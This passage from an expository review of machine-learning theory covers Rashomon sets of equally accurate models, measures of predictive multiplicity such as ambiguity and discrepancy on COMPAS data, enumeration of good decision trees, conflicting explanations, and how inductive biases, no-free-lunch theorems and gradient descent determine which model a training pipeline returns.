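Several of these definitions use training loss, although developers select models by holdout score. Marx and colleagues can justify using training loss because their linear models, with about 20 features, have nearly equal training and test errors. A large neural network can memorise its training set, so models with the same training loss may have quite different holdout accuracies, and a definition for such networks has to use holdout data. Marx and colleagues recommend a tolerance wide enough that the set probably includes the model that would do best in deployment. For the earlier pair of models tested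 on 10,000 examples, that suggests roughly half a percentage point.

### Models from the same pipeline

Freiesleben and colleagues object to defining the set by similar scores. They define a Rashomon model as one that the same selection process could have returned from the same dataset, at the same required level of performance, if the choices H had come out differently. They define a Rashomon set as a random sample of such models, and argue that its members then have equal support from both the data and the background knowledge the developer built into the pipeline.

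The two definitions can produce very different sets. Under the score definition, every point on the two-sensor line belongs to the set, including (1000, −499.5), which predicts 1,000 when the second sensor breaks. A pipeline that always runs gradient descent from zero always returns (0.2, 0.4), so under the process definition the set contains only one model and there is no conflict. If the pipeline instead draws each starting weight from a standard normal distribution, the predictions for the broken sensor have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of about 0.9. A prediction of 1,000 is possible in theory but will never happen in practice.

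Random sampling also shows roughly how often the pipeline would make a given decision. If 30 of 100 sampled models reject a loan applicant, a new run of the pipeline has about a 30 per cent chance of rejecting her, and she could use this figure to contest the decision. A complete list of the good models in a class can't provide that estimate, because it doesn't show how often the pipeline would return each one.

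The drawback of the process definition is that developers have to decide which choices to treat as fixed and which could have come out differently. A team gets a narrow set if it fixes the architecture and varies only the seed, and a wider one if it admits that it might have used any of five architectures. Developers rarely know how likely they were to choose differently, and a developer who fixes everything, including the seed, gets a set of one without having any better evidence for her model. The score definition is therefore better for judging what the data can rule out, and the process definition for estimating what a particular pipeline might have produced.

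### How far two models can disagree

With yes-or-no labels, two models disagree on a case exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right. Let e₁ and e₂ be their error rates and b the share of cases on which both are wrong. The first model is wrong alone on e₁ − b of the cases, and the second on e₂ − b, so the disagreement rate is

d = e₁ + e₂ − 2b

The models in the McNemar example had error rates of 9.9 and 10.1 per cent and were both wrong on 6 per cent of cases, so they disagreed on 9.9 + 10.1 − (2 × 6) = 8 per cent. The scores determine the error rates, e₁ and e₂, but not b, the share of cases that both models get wrong. If both models are 90 per cent accurate, b can be anything from 0 to 10 per cent, so they may disagree on as many as 20 per cent of cases or on none.

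| Accuracy of both models | Disagreement if all errors are shared | If errors are independent | If no errors are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 90% | 0% | 18% | 20% |
| 80% | 0% | 32% | 40% |
| 67% | 0% | 44% | 66% |

High accuracy therefore limits conflict between any two models, but it limits conflict across a whole set much less. Divide the cases into ten equal groups, and suppose that each of ten models is wrong on a different group. Every model is 90 per cent accurate and any two disagree on 20 per cent of cases, but on every case one model contradicts the other nine. Conflict on every case requires at least ten such models, since each one's errors cover only a tenth of the cases. If the models were 99 per cent accurate, it would require at least a hundred.

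A majority vote of the ten models would be right every time, so models can disagree on a case that isn't finely balanced. Real models also share many errors, because some cases are hard for all of them.

Marx and colleagues give a small example of this conflict in an ordinary model class, linear classifiers. Their dataset has 100 points with two features, each 0 or 1, and 25 points for each combination. The label is positive if exactly one feature is 1, a pattern known as XOR. A linear classifier divides the plane with a straight line, and no straight line separates these labels. It can get at most three of the four groups right, and there are four ways to do so, each misclassifying a different group. All four classifiers are 75 per cent accurate, but any two disagree on 50 points, and on each of the 100 points one classifier disagrees with the other three.

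### Ambiguity and discrepancy

To measure conflict on real data, Marx and colleagues defined two quantities, both relative to a baseline model h₀. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one model in the Rashomon set contradicts the baseline:

ambiguity = (1/n) · Σᵢ max over h of 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if the developer replaced the baseline with one other model from the set:

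discrepancy = max over h of (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

The bracket equals 1 when the two models disagree and 0 otherwise. The two measures differ only in the order of the sum and the maximum. Ambiguity can use a different model to contradict the baseline on each case, whereas discrepancy must use the same model for all cases, so discrepancy can never exceed ambiguity. In the ten-model example, discrepancy is 20 per cent and ambiguity is 100 per cent.

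A competing model's error rate is at most ε above the baseline's error rate, e₀, so by the disagreement formula, discrepancy is at most 2·e₀ + ε. If the baseline is wrong a third of the time, this bound allows about two thirds of all predictions to change.

Marx and colleagues calculated discrepancy and ambiguity for linear classifiers that predict whether defendants or released prisoners will be rearrested or fail to appear in court. They built eight datasets, each covering between 5,380 and 114,522 people, from three collections of US records. To calculate the discrepancy, they used an optimisation program to find the classifier that agrees least with the baseline while staying within the tolerance. To calculate the ambiguity, they used the program to find, for each person, the most accurate classifier that reverses that person's prediction, and checked whether it was still within the tolerance.

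On the COMPAS arrest data, which the news organisation ProPublica published in 2016, a tolerance of one percentage point gave a discrepancy of 17 per cent and an ambiguity of 44 per cent. Across all eight datasets, the ambiguity at this tolerance ranged from 4 to 53 per cent. It also differed between groups, and on the COMPAS data about violent rearrest it was 72.9 per cent for African-Americans and 37.2 per cent for Caucasians.

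These figures come from training data. On the test set, the COMPAS classifier that differed most from the baseline still gave a different prediction for 15.1 per cent of people. Its test error was 34.5 per cent, compared with 33.4 per cent for the baseline. With around 1,080 people in the test set, the standard error of that gap is about 1.2 points, so a developer couldn't have told from the test scores which classifier was better.

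Marx and colleagues also trained 1,100 logistic regression classifiers with different penalties on the weights, as a developer without special software might do. Within the same tolerance, this pool gave an ambiguity of 10 per cent and a discrepancy of 7 per cent. They conclude that such a pool can reveal conflict but cannot rule it out.

The gap between 44 and 10 per cent shows the practical effect of the disputed choice of definition. A person counts towards the 44 per cent if any linear classifier within the tolerance would reverse her prediction, even one that no usual method would return. The 10 per cent includes only people whose prediction depends on a setting that a developer might have changed, and it would rise if the pool included other methods. Anyone who quotes an ambiguity figure should say which models it covers.

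Equally accurate models that predict quantities can conflict even more, since a model may concentrate its errors in one place. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (Albini, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) shows this for forecasts over time. Suppose two models each make 25 hourly forecasts with an average squared error of 1. Both could be exactly right for 24 hours and off by 5 in the same remaining hour, one too high and the other too low, so that their forecasts for that hour are 10 apart. Albini and colleagues tested 19 neural network architectures on 11 datasets and found that near-optimal models often forecast changes in opposite directions. They compute ambiguity and discrepancy over all pairs of models, because two models that are each fairly close to the best one may be far from each other.

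### Listing every good decision tree

An optimisation program can find the extremes of a Rashomon set without listing its members, but for decision trees, researchers can list every member. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no questions to a case, such as whether a defendant has any prior convictions, and each path through the questions ends in a leaf that gives the prediction. Even with only ten yes-or-no features and at most four levels of questions, there are more than 9 × 10²⁰ possible trees, too many to check one by one.

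Xin and colleagues wrote the first algorithm to list the complete Rashomon set for sparse trees, which have few leaves. They call it TreeFARMS. It scores each tree by

objective = training error + λ · (number of leaves)

With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf lowers the objective only if it reduces the error by more than one percentage point. TreeFARMS first uses an existing algorithm to find the best tree and sets a threshold at (1 + ε) times that tree's objective. It then builds trees piece by piece. For each unfinished tree, it calculates the best objective that any completed version could reach, assuming the unfinished parts make as few errors as possible. If that objective is above the threshold, the algorithm discards the unfinished tree and every tree that could be built from it.

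Suppose the best tree has an error of 20 per cent and four leaves, and ε is 0.1. Its objective is 0.24, so the threshold is 0.264. An unfinished tree with three leaves whose finished part already gets 24 per cent of all cases wrong has an objective of at least 0.27, however it is extended. Identical cases with conflicting labels raise this minimum further, because any tree must get some of them wrong. TreeFARMS saves memory by storing subtrees with the same objective together instead of writing out every complete tree.

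On Monk2, a small benchmark dataset, TreeFARMS found about 10⁸ trees within 10 per cent of the best objective in 46 seconds. In the same time, a standard program that samples trees at random found 488 distinct trees, and other methods found around 20,000. Most of the trees from the sampler and these other methods fell outside the Rashomon set. For COMPAS, with λ = 0.005 and a tolerance of 15 per cent, the Rashomon set contained 10¹² trees, too many to hold in memory.

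These numbers can overstate how many different, equally accurate models there are. The tolerance is relative, so if the best COMPAS tree has an objective of about 0.35, a tolerance of 15 per cent admits trees that are up to 5 percentage points less accurate. A holdout test with a few thousand examples would rule out many of those. Many trees are also the same model in a different form. If the label is positive only when two features are both 1, it makes no difference which feature a tree tests first. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) checked the Rashomon sets of four datasets and found a substantial number of trees with identical decision logic, which therefore do not conflict. The problem is larger in neural networks, as Parikh points out, because reordering the neurons within a layer changes the list of weights without changing any output, and a layer of ten neurons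 has more than 3.6 million orderings.

*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) describes a newer algorithm that returns trees in order of quality, up to a hundred times faster than TreeFARMS. The user can stop it at any point and doesn't have to guess a tolerance in advance. The approximate method in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) took 35 seconds on a dataset of 5,000 examples, while SORTeD took more than 34 hours. A third method took 43 minutes on the same data and returned no trees from the intended set.

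All these algorithms require yes-or-no features, so someone must first turn a number such as age into questions like "over 45?" *ArborEnum* (2026) removes that step and reports that coarse conversion can hide many good trees, along with important features and conflicting predictions.

Complete lists remain impossible for most other models. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), some methods for other model classes calculate only extreme properties of the set, as Marx and colleagues did. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) treats a full list as infeasible for neural networks and instead samples variants of a trained network by switching off random parts of it. This takes little compute, but Parikh notes that networks produced this way, or by changing only the seed, often work in much the same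 way despite their different weights. Estimates from such samples are therefore likely to be too low.

### Why so many good models exist

Parikh sorts the causes into statistical, structural and procedural ones. The statistical causes are noise and samples too small to separate models of different quality.

Noise in the labels brings scores closer together. Suppose a random 20 per cent of yes-or-no labels are wrong. A model whose true accuracy is a then scores 0.2 + 0.6·a on average, so models with true accuracies of 92 and 90 per cent score 75.2 and 74 per cent. The gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.2, although the models disagree with each other as often as before. Detecting the smaller gap requires 2.8 times as many test examples, by the sample-size formula from the previous section.

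Semenova and colleagues (2023), as summarised by Parikh, described a less direct way that noise leads to large Rashomon sets. Noise makes a model's loss vary more from one sample to the next, which widens the gap between performance on training data and on new data. Developers then use simpler model classes to avoid overfitting, and these tend to have a larger Rashomon ratio, which is the size of the Rashomon set divided by the size of the whole class.

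This helps explain why simple models often do as well as complex ones on noisy data about people. But the result is about the proportion of good models in a class, not their number. A small class in which one model in ten is good may contain fewer good models than a huge class in which one in a million is. The third step also depends on what developers do, so the argument fails if a developer keeps a complex model class despite the noise.

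Parikh states that statistical multiplicity vanishes with unlimited data. That is true of models that look equally good only because of sampling error, but the Rashomon set doesn't necessarily shrink to one model. If the tolerance stays at one percentage point, every model whose true loss is within one point of the best remains in the set, however much data there is. To benefit from a larger sample, a developer has to tighten the tolerance as the margin of error falls.

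Structural causes persist whatever the sample size. One is missing information, as with the two sensors and the early case counts. Parikh gives an example from causal research with three variables. In one model, X affects Y and Y affects Z. In another, Y affects both X and Z. Both models imply that X and Z are unrelated among cases with the same Y, but changing X would change Z only in the first. Passive observation can't distinguish the two models, however much data it provides. An experiment that changes X could, and so could a well-justified assumption about which variable comes first.

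The other structural cause is a loss function with several global minima, as neural networks have. More data of the same kind may still leave more than one. Some of these minima are the same network with its units reordered, so their predictions are identical and don't conflict.

Procedural causes come from the developer's methods. A training run may stop early, or end at a different model because it started from a different point. Common tree-building programs choose one question at a time without looking ahead, so they rarely find the best trees. Restricting the model class can also create ties. The four linear classifiers for XOR would stay tied even with a million points in the same proportions. A model class that allowed two lines would contain a perfect model and end the tie. More computation or a broader class can remove such causes, but more data alone usually can't.

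Parikh acknowledges that the categories interact. They also mix two questions, why many good models exist and why a pipeline returns a particular one. In the two-sensor example, a whole line of perfect models exists because information is missing. The starting weights only determine which of these models the developer gets, and a better optimiser would still return one of them.

### Conflicting explanations

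Breiman originally worried about explanations, which can conflict even when models make the same predictions. Marx and colleagues illustrate this with two classifiers that give the same answer for every training example, although one relies mainly on the first feature and the other mainly on the second.

Each COMPAS classifier adds up points for a defendant's characteristics and predicts rearrest if the total is high enough, but the classifiers weight those characteristics differently. In the baseline, being 46 or older lowers the score by 16.4 points, while facing a misdemeanour charge instead of a felony lowers it by only 0.2. In the competing classifier that disagrees with the baseline most, the two count almost equally, at 7.8 and 7.5 points. Whether the type of charge matters much to a defendant's score therefore depends on which classifier the court uses.

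A common measure of a feature's importance is how much shuffling its values among the examples raises a model's error. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019) proposed reporting the range from the lowest to the highest importance a feature has for any model in the Rashomon set, instead of a single value. They call this range model class reliance. Every model in the set relies heavily on the feature if the lowest value is large, and none does if the highest value is small.

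The two-sensor example has an extreme range. Let V be the variance of the first reading. Shuffling the first sensor raises the average squared error by 2·w1²·V, and shuffling the second raises it by 8·w2²·V.

| Weights (w1, w2) | Importance of first sensor | Importance of second sensor |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2V | 0 |
| (0.2, 0.4) | 0.08V | 1.28V |
| (0, 0.5) | 0 | 2V |

In the model that gradient descent finds when started from zero, the second sensor looks sixteen times as important as the first. But across all perfect models without negative weights, each sensor's importance ranges from 0 to 2V, so either sensor alone is enough for perfect predictions.

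On real data, the range sometimes gives a clear answer. Xin and colleagues calculated it exactly for trees within 5 per cent of the best objective. In their data from a survey about whether people would accept a coupon for a bar, how often a person already went to bars was the most important variable for every good tree, so this finding doesn't depend on which tree a developer picks. On COMPAS, the number of prior offences was very important to some of the good trees. In *Position Paper*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues list more reliable measures of importance among the benefits of studying many good models together.

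Comparisons between different kinds of model are harder to interpret. Parikh cites results on a credit-scoring dataset from the company FICO, in which boosted trees (a model that combines many small decision trees) relied most on an external risk score, while logistic regression relied most on how much of their available credit people were using. But the models weren't equally good. Their scores for ranking applicants ranged from 0.757 to 0.801, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so part of the conflict may come from weaker models missing something.

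Neural networks can also conflict in the broader concepts they use. Parikh describes an experiment by Feng and colleagues (2025), who trained several accurate image classifiers to reason differently from one another. One recognised tigers by their colour and stripes, another by traits of a predator, and another by the jungle around them. Because the training rewarded such differences, the experiment shows only that they are possible, not that they are common.

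Explanation methods sometimes misidentify the features a model uses. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) shows that someone can replace a model with one that makes identical predictions but causes standard explanation tools to report the wrong features. A company could use this to hide that its model relies on a protected attribute such as race. The paper reports that its test, AXE, detected every such case in its experiments.

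Even a single trained model can have many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. They then looked for mechanistic explanations, which state what algorithm a network runs and which of its parts carry out each step.

The researchers first searched for circuits, parts of the network that give the right answers on their own, and found 85 perfect ones. For each circuit, they listed every consistent way of reading its neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR. There were about 536 readings per circuit on average, and 45,543 in total. They also worked in reverse, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that matched their steps. The test required that changing an intermediate value in the algorithm affect the output in the same way as the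 corresponding change inside the network. Both algorithms passed, with 159 perfect matches between them.

When Méloux and colleagues increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

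They find so many explanations partly because they count the same algorithm in two different places as two incompatible explanations. Someone who only wants to know the algorithm would count far fewer, but would still have to choose, because both algorithms tested fitted perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem either, since simplicity never singled out one explanation in their experiments.

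The networks are also far smaller than any in practical use. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues could search only the last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. They accept that large language models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why. They also consider a less strict view, that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. Several explanations can then be equally useful to a developer, as long as they predict the same results from the changes she plans to make.

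## How inductive biases select a model

When several models fit the data equally well, the pipeline's inductive bias largely determines which one it returns. Waters and Honenberger (2024) write in *AI Biases as Asymmetries* that any inference beyond the training data requires treating the candidates unequally in some way, so "bias" here does not imply prejudice or error.

### Why data alone are not enough

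*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses bowls of oatmeal as an example. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Each kind is either tasty or not. Suppose a learner has tried six of them. There are four ways to label the other two, all consistent with the six results. Two of the four make the seventh kind tasty and two do not, so a vote among them is tied. To make a prediction, the learner has to favour some of the four labellings over the rest, and the data don't justify that preference.

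Using the seventh kind as a holdout example rules out two of the four labellings. The remaining two disagree about the eighth kind, so holdout performance still doesn't determine which one to choose.

No rule that draws conclusions from data alone can succeed in all circumstances, so every such rule has a bias that determines where it does well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald trace this insight to several computer scientists, the earliest being Tom Mitchell in 1980.

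Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give the count for any finite task. With n possible inputs, k possible labels and m labelled examples, k^(n−m) functions fit the examples. For any unseen input, exactly k^(n−m−1) of them give each possible label. In their example, inputs and labels are the numbers 0 to 18, and arithmetic wraps around at 19, as on a clock. The training data are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit, including

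f₁(x) = x

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

At 0, f₁ gives 0 and f₂ gives 9. Almost everyone would choose f₁, but the three examples support both equally.

Learning theory gives a reason to prefer a small class of functions, which is less likely to fit three points by luck, but it doesn't determine which small class to choose. f₁ belongs to the class of straight lines a₁x + a₀, which has only 361 members in this arithmetic, compared with 130,321 cubics. But f₂ also belongs to a class of 361 functions, those of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. This class looks contrived because Ebtekar and colleagues built it around f₂, but it is as small as the class of lines and does as well when f₂ is the true function as the lines do when f₁ is.

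### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer turned this kind of counting into theorems in the 1990s. Take a task with yes-or-no labels and finitely many possible inputs. A learning situation D is a probability distribution over inputs and their labels. An algorithm A receives a sample S from D and returns a classifier A(S). Let L(A(S)) be the classifier's error rate on inputs outside the sample. If all learning situations are equally probable, then for every algorithm and every sample size smaller than the number of possible inputs,

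E[L(A(S))] = 1/2

In the oatmeal example, the two untasted kinds have four possible labellings. Whatever a learner predicts for them, it gets both right under one labelling, one right under two, and neither under the fourth.

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. On this view, cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data and keeps the candidate that scores best, is no better justified than "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the one that scores worst.

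Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept the theorem but reject this conclusion, because it depends on treating all learning situations as equally probable. Under that assumption, the label of each unseen input is as random as a coin toss, however many examples the learner has seen, so the assumption already makes learning impossible. Wolpert replied that anyone who prefers a different distribution has to justify it. They answer that he has to justify his own, and they doubt that probabilities over learning situations mean much.

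They defend a weaker statement that needs no such distribution. Any algorithm that takes only data as input does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. In one textbook version, where the training sample includes at most half the possible inputs, every algorithm has an expected error of at least a quarter in some situation where another algorithm has no error. This rules out a universal learner, but it does not imply that all learners are equally good.

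Many standard algorithms also take a second input. Empirical risk minimisation needs a class F of candidate classifiers as well as the data, and it returns the member of F with the fewest training errors. If F is finite and the n training examples are independent draws from one source, the expected error of the result exceeds that of the best classifier in F by at most

√(ln|F| / 2n)

With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 examples, that is 1.9 percentage points. An algorithm that picked the classifier with the most training errors would end up equally close to the worst member of F. So for a given class, minimising errors is provably the better method. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call this a model-relative justification, where "model" means the class F.

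The developer still has to justify the choice of F, and then the assumptions behind that choice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that this regress leads back to the general philosophical problem of induction. They also note that their account fits deep learning less neatly, because method and model are harder to separate there. The guarantee also doesn't determine which model to select when several tie. Their description of empirical risk minimisation includes "some arbitrary rule for breaking ties", and the bound holds for any such rule.

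### The minimum-norm solution

As with the two sensors, gradient descent breaks ties without an explicit rule. Suppose a linear model has three weights and there are two training examples, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), both with the label 3. A model fits them if w1 + w3 = 3 and w2 + w3 = 3, so the perfect solutions are (1 + t, 1 + t, 2 − t) for any number t. Three of them are:

| Weights | Sum of squares | Prediction on (0, 0, 1) | Prediction on (1, 1, 1) |
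|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 2) | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| (0, 0, 3) | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| (3, 3, 0) | 18 | 0 | 6 |

Gradient descent that starts at zero and takes small enough steps again returns the perfect model with the smallest sum of squared parameters, here (1, 1, 2). Researchers call this the minimum-norm solution.

The proof is short. Every step adds some multiple of the training inputs to the weights, so the final weights w are a combination of those inputs. Here they are (1, 0, 1) + (0, 1, 1), and the third feature gets the most weight because it appears in both examples. Any other perfect model has weights w + d, where d changes none of the predictions on the training inputs. That makes d perpendicular to every training input and therefore to w. By Pythagoras' theorem,

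‖w + d‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖d‖²

so every other perfect model has a larger sum of squares. In the example, d is t·(1, 1, −1) and the sum of squares is 6 + 3t². The argument works for any number of weights. If the rows of a matrix X are the training inputs, none of them a combination of the others, and y lists the labels, then gradient descent from zero returns w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

Tasks with yes-or-no labels usually use the logistic loss, which keeps falling as a model becomes more confident in correct answers. If a straight boundary can separate the two classes, many usually can, and gradient descent moves towards the one with the largest margin, or distance to the nearest training example. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) summarises research on the preferences for small weights and large margins. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks*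 (2020) criticises proofs of such results for usually covering one architecture at a time and often assuming that training converges.

### Features, architecture, penalties and augmented data

The same training algorithm can return a different model if the developer changes the units of a feature. Suppose the third feature in the example is a length in centimetres, and a colleague records it in millimetres instead. Its values are ten times larger, so a weight one tenth the size has the same effect and adds less to the norm. When only the third feature is present, the minimum-norm model's prediction rises from 2 to 2.99. In decimetres, the feature needs a larger weight, which adds more to the norm, and the prediction falls to 0.06. All three models fit the training data perfectly.

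A network's architecture makes some functions impossible to represent and others easy. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) uses small image networks whose first layer is convolutional, meaning that it slides the same few filters across the whole image. Its six filters of 3 × 3 pixels have 54 weights in total. A layer with a separate weight for every connection from the 784 input pixels to the 4,704 outputs would need about 3.7 million. The convolutional layer responds to a given stroke in the same way wherever it appears, even if the training images only show it in one corner. The larger layer could fit those images just as well without responding to the stroke anywhere else.

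Ebtekar and colleagues recount how convolutional networks overtook methods that relied on hand-designed image features, and how architectures with even less built-in structure then largely replaced convolutional networks. Removing structure leaves more models that fit the data, so which one is selected depends on other parts of the pipeline.

A very small penalty on complexity makes a pipeline return approximately the perfect model with the lowest penalty. In the three-weight example, that model is (1, 1, 2) if the penalty is on the sum of squared weights and (0, 0, 3) if it is on the sum of absolute values. A penalty on polynomial degree would select f₁ over f₂. Bayesian methods express the same kind of preference through a prior, which assigns each model a probability before any data arrive. According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, a common prior for logistic regression is a bell curve centred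 on zero, which makes small weights more probable.

Data augmentation adds altered copies of training examples with their labels unchanged. Suppose every zebra photograph in a dataset shows both stripes and a horse-like outline, and no other animal has either. A model that uses the stripes and a model that uses the outline then fit the data equally well. If the developer adds copies in which random patterns replace the stripes, the stripe model makes mistakes on them, and training favours the outline. Distorting the outlines and keeping the stripes would favour the stripes instead. The developer assumes that the alterations don't change the correct label, and this assumption may be wrong. For example, turning images of handwritten digits upside down would teach a model to label many nines as sixes.

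### The preference of neural networks for simple functions

Architecture can favour a function without excluding the alternatives, because some functions correspond to many more settings of the weights than others do. For example, suppose a single artificial neuron has two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b is above zero and 0 otherwise, where w1, w2 and b are each 1 or −1. There are eight settings of these weights and 16 possible functions of the inputs. Three settings produce the function that always outputs 0. Five other functions come from one setting each, and the remaining ten, including XOR, come from none. Choosing a setting at random is therefore far from choosing a function uniformly at random.

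Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2019) studied the same effect in deep networks. According to Pakman and colleagues' summary, the probability that random weights produce a given function varies by orders of magnitude and falls roughly exponentially with the function's complexity. Teney and colleagues (2024) found that, in common architectures, most random weights produce functions with a characteristic complexity, which is often low.

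In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) also varied the strength of the preference for simple functions. When they moved networks into a "chaotic" regime, this preference weakened and performance on new data got worse. This is better evidence than a correlation, because it links performance to a property that the researchers altered. The effect also depends on the task, since a preference for simple functions helps when the truth is simple by the same measure.

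Pakman and colleagues explain why such a preference reduces the amount of data a learner needs. If a learner draws random networks until one fits the training data, and each draw has probability p of producing the true function, the search takes at most about 1/p draws on average. The learner has effectively chosen from about 1/p candidates, even if the architecture can represent far more functions. The number of examples it needs grows with the logarithm of 1/p, so a simple true function with a p of one in a million requires little data.

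### Gradient descent or the volume of parameter space

Chiang and colleagues (2023) argued in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* that the bias of gradient descent is secondary in explaining why trained networks do well on new data. Under their volume hypothesis, weight settings that fit the training data and do well on new data take up much more of the space of possible weights than settings that fit but do badly. Any method that finds a fitting model would then probably find a good one. They tested this with "Guess and Check", which draws random weights until a network labels all the training examples correctly, and reported that the resulting networks did about as well on new data as trained ones.

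Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison of gradient descent with random sampling and attributed their similar test accuracy to poor starting weights. They trained on 16 images of handwritten zeros and sevens and collected 2,000 networks with each method, all with perfect training accuracy. With starting weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had done, gradient descent averaged 83.6 per cent accuracy on test images and random sampling averaged 82.8 per cent. With standard starting weights, which are scaled to suit each layer, gradient descent reached 96.3 per cent.

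The larger starting weights made the networks' outputs very large, so once a network classified all 16 images correctly, its loss was already close to zero. The gradients were then tiny, and training stalled with the decision boundary close to some of the images. The scale of the weights did not affect random sampling, because in these networks multiplying all of a layer's weights by the same positive number changes the size of the outputs but not which is largest.

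The experiment also indicates how much the architecture contributes. By the no-free-lunch argument, a function drawn at random from all those that fit 16 images would average 50 per cent accuracy on the rest. Random networks scored 33 points higher without gradient descent, and gradient descent added another 13.5 points. The sizes of these gains are specific to this task, but both the architecture and gradient descent contributed substantially.

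Peleg and Hein also varied the width and depth of the networks. Wider layers improved the results of gradient descent and left random sampling mostly unaffected, so Peleg and Hein credit the improvement to gradient descent. Adding layers made both methods worse to a similar degree, which they attribute to the architecture. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves a related contrast for networks that factorise matrices, where the volume hypothesis fails as the networks get wider and holds as they get deeper.

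Guess and Check is only feasible with very little data. A random yes-or-no function fits 16 examples about once in 65,000 draws and 32 examples about once in 4.3 billion. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples. Yang and colleagues (2026) avoided this limit with simulation methods from molecular physics and worked with larger datasets. In many of their models, the most common test performance among weights that fit the training data well matched or exceeded that of carefully tuned gradient descent. In one case, the effect disappeared when the network was wide enough.

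Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They trained networks whose weights could only be 1 or −1 on 30, 300 or 600 images of digits or clothing. Even their smallest network had 75,958 weights and therefore 2^75,958 possible settings, too many to check individually. They instead estimated how many settings produced each combination of training and test accuracy, using a method from physics called the Wang–Landau algorithm. The algorithm takes a random walk through the settings, changing a few weights at a time, and penalizes combinations of accuracies each time it visits them, so that it becomes less likely to return. Combinations with more settings need larger penalties before the walk visits all combinations equally often, so the size of the penalty gives an estimate of how many settings each combination has.

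They then compared the most common test accuracy among networks that fit the training data perfectly with the accuracy gradient descent achieved. Across three architectures and two datasets, gradient descent's advantage generally shrank as the training set grew. This fits both earlier findings. However, the experiment stopped at 600 images, and networks with two-valued weights may behave differently from ordinary ones.

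Researchers can also test the volume hypothesis by measuring the regions around trained models, but *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) explains why a small region would not refute it. Many separate small regions could add up to a large volume if their models do similarly well on new data. Pakman and colleagues also object on conceptual grounds that volume alone cannot explain success, because whether a region contains good models depends on the true function, which the training data do not determine. They regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) makes the compatible point that if gradient descent behaves much like random sampling, the simplicity of random networks would explain the simplicity of trained ones.

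Developers can change the optimiser more easily than they can measure volumes, so the practical question is how much a different optimiser would change the model. These experiments don't settle that question because they compare only average accuracy.

### Whether a good holdout score vindicates the bias

Many developers would answer the no-free-lunch theorems by pointing to the holdout score, arguing that if a model does well on examples it was not trained on, its bias must suit the problem.

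Sterkenburg and Grünwald consider a developer who runs m algorithms on half of n examples and keeps the model with the lowest error on the other half. For data from the same source, the model's expected error is provably at most √(ln m / n) above that of the best algorithm on her list. With 50 algorithms and 20,000 examples, the difference is at most 1.4 percentage points. The bound holds whatever the algorithms' inductive biases, so the developer will tend to choose one that suits the source if her list includes one.

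A holdout test can't determine which models to try. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a statistician with no inductive bias, who draws random functions that fit the training data and tries each on the holdout set until one passes. With 20 yes-or-no holdout examples, about one function in a million gets them all right. That function will still do no better than chance on new inputs, because its answers there have no connection to its answers on the holdout set. Now suppose a developer commits to a single model in advance and it gets all 20 right. Her result is informative because her inductive bias led her to test one model instead of a million, and a model that is only 80 per cent accurate would pass about 1 per cent of the time.

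A good score also supports every bias that would have produced it. If a source only ever supplies the inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), all three models in the earlier table score perfectly. For the input (0, 0, 1), however, the model with small weights predicts 2 and the one with few features predicts 3. The score justifies each bias for inputs like those in the holdout set, but a developer who expects (0, 0, 1) in use needs some other reason to choose between the biases.

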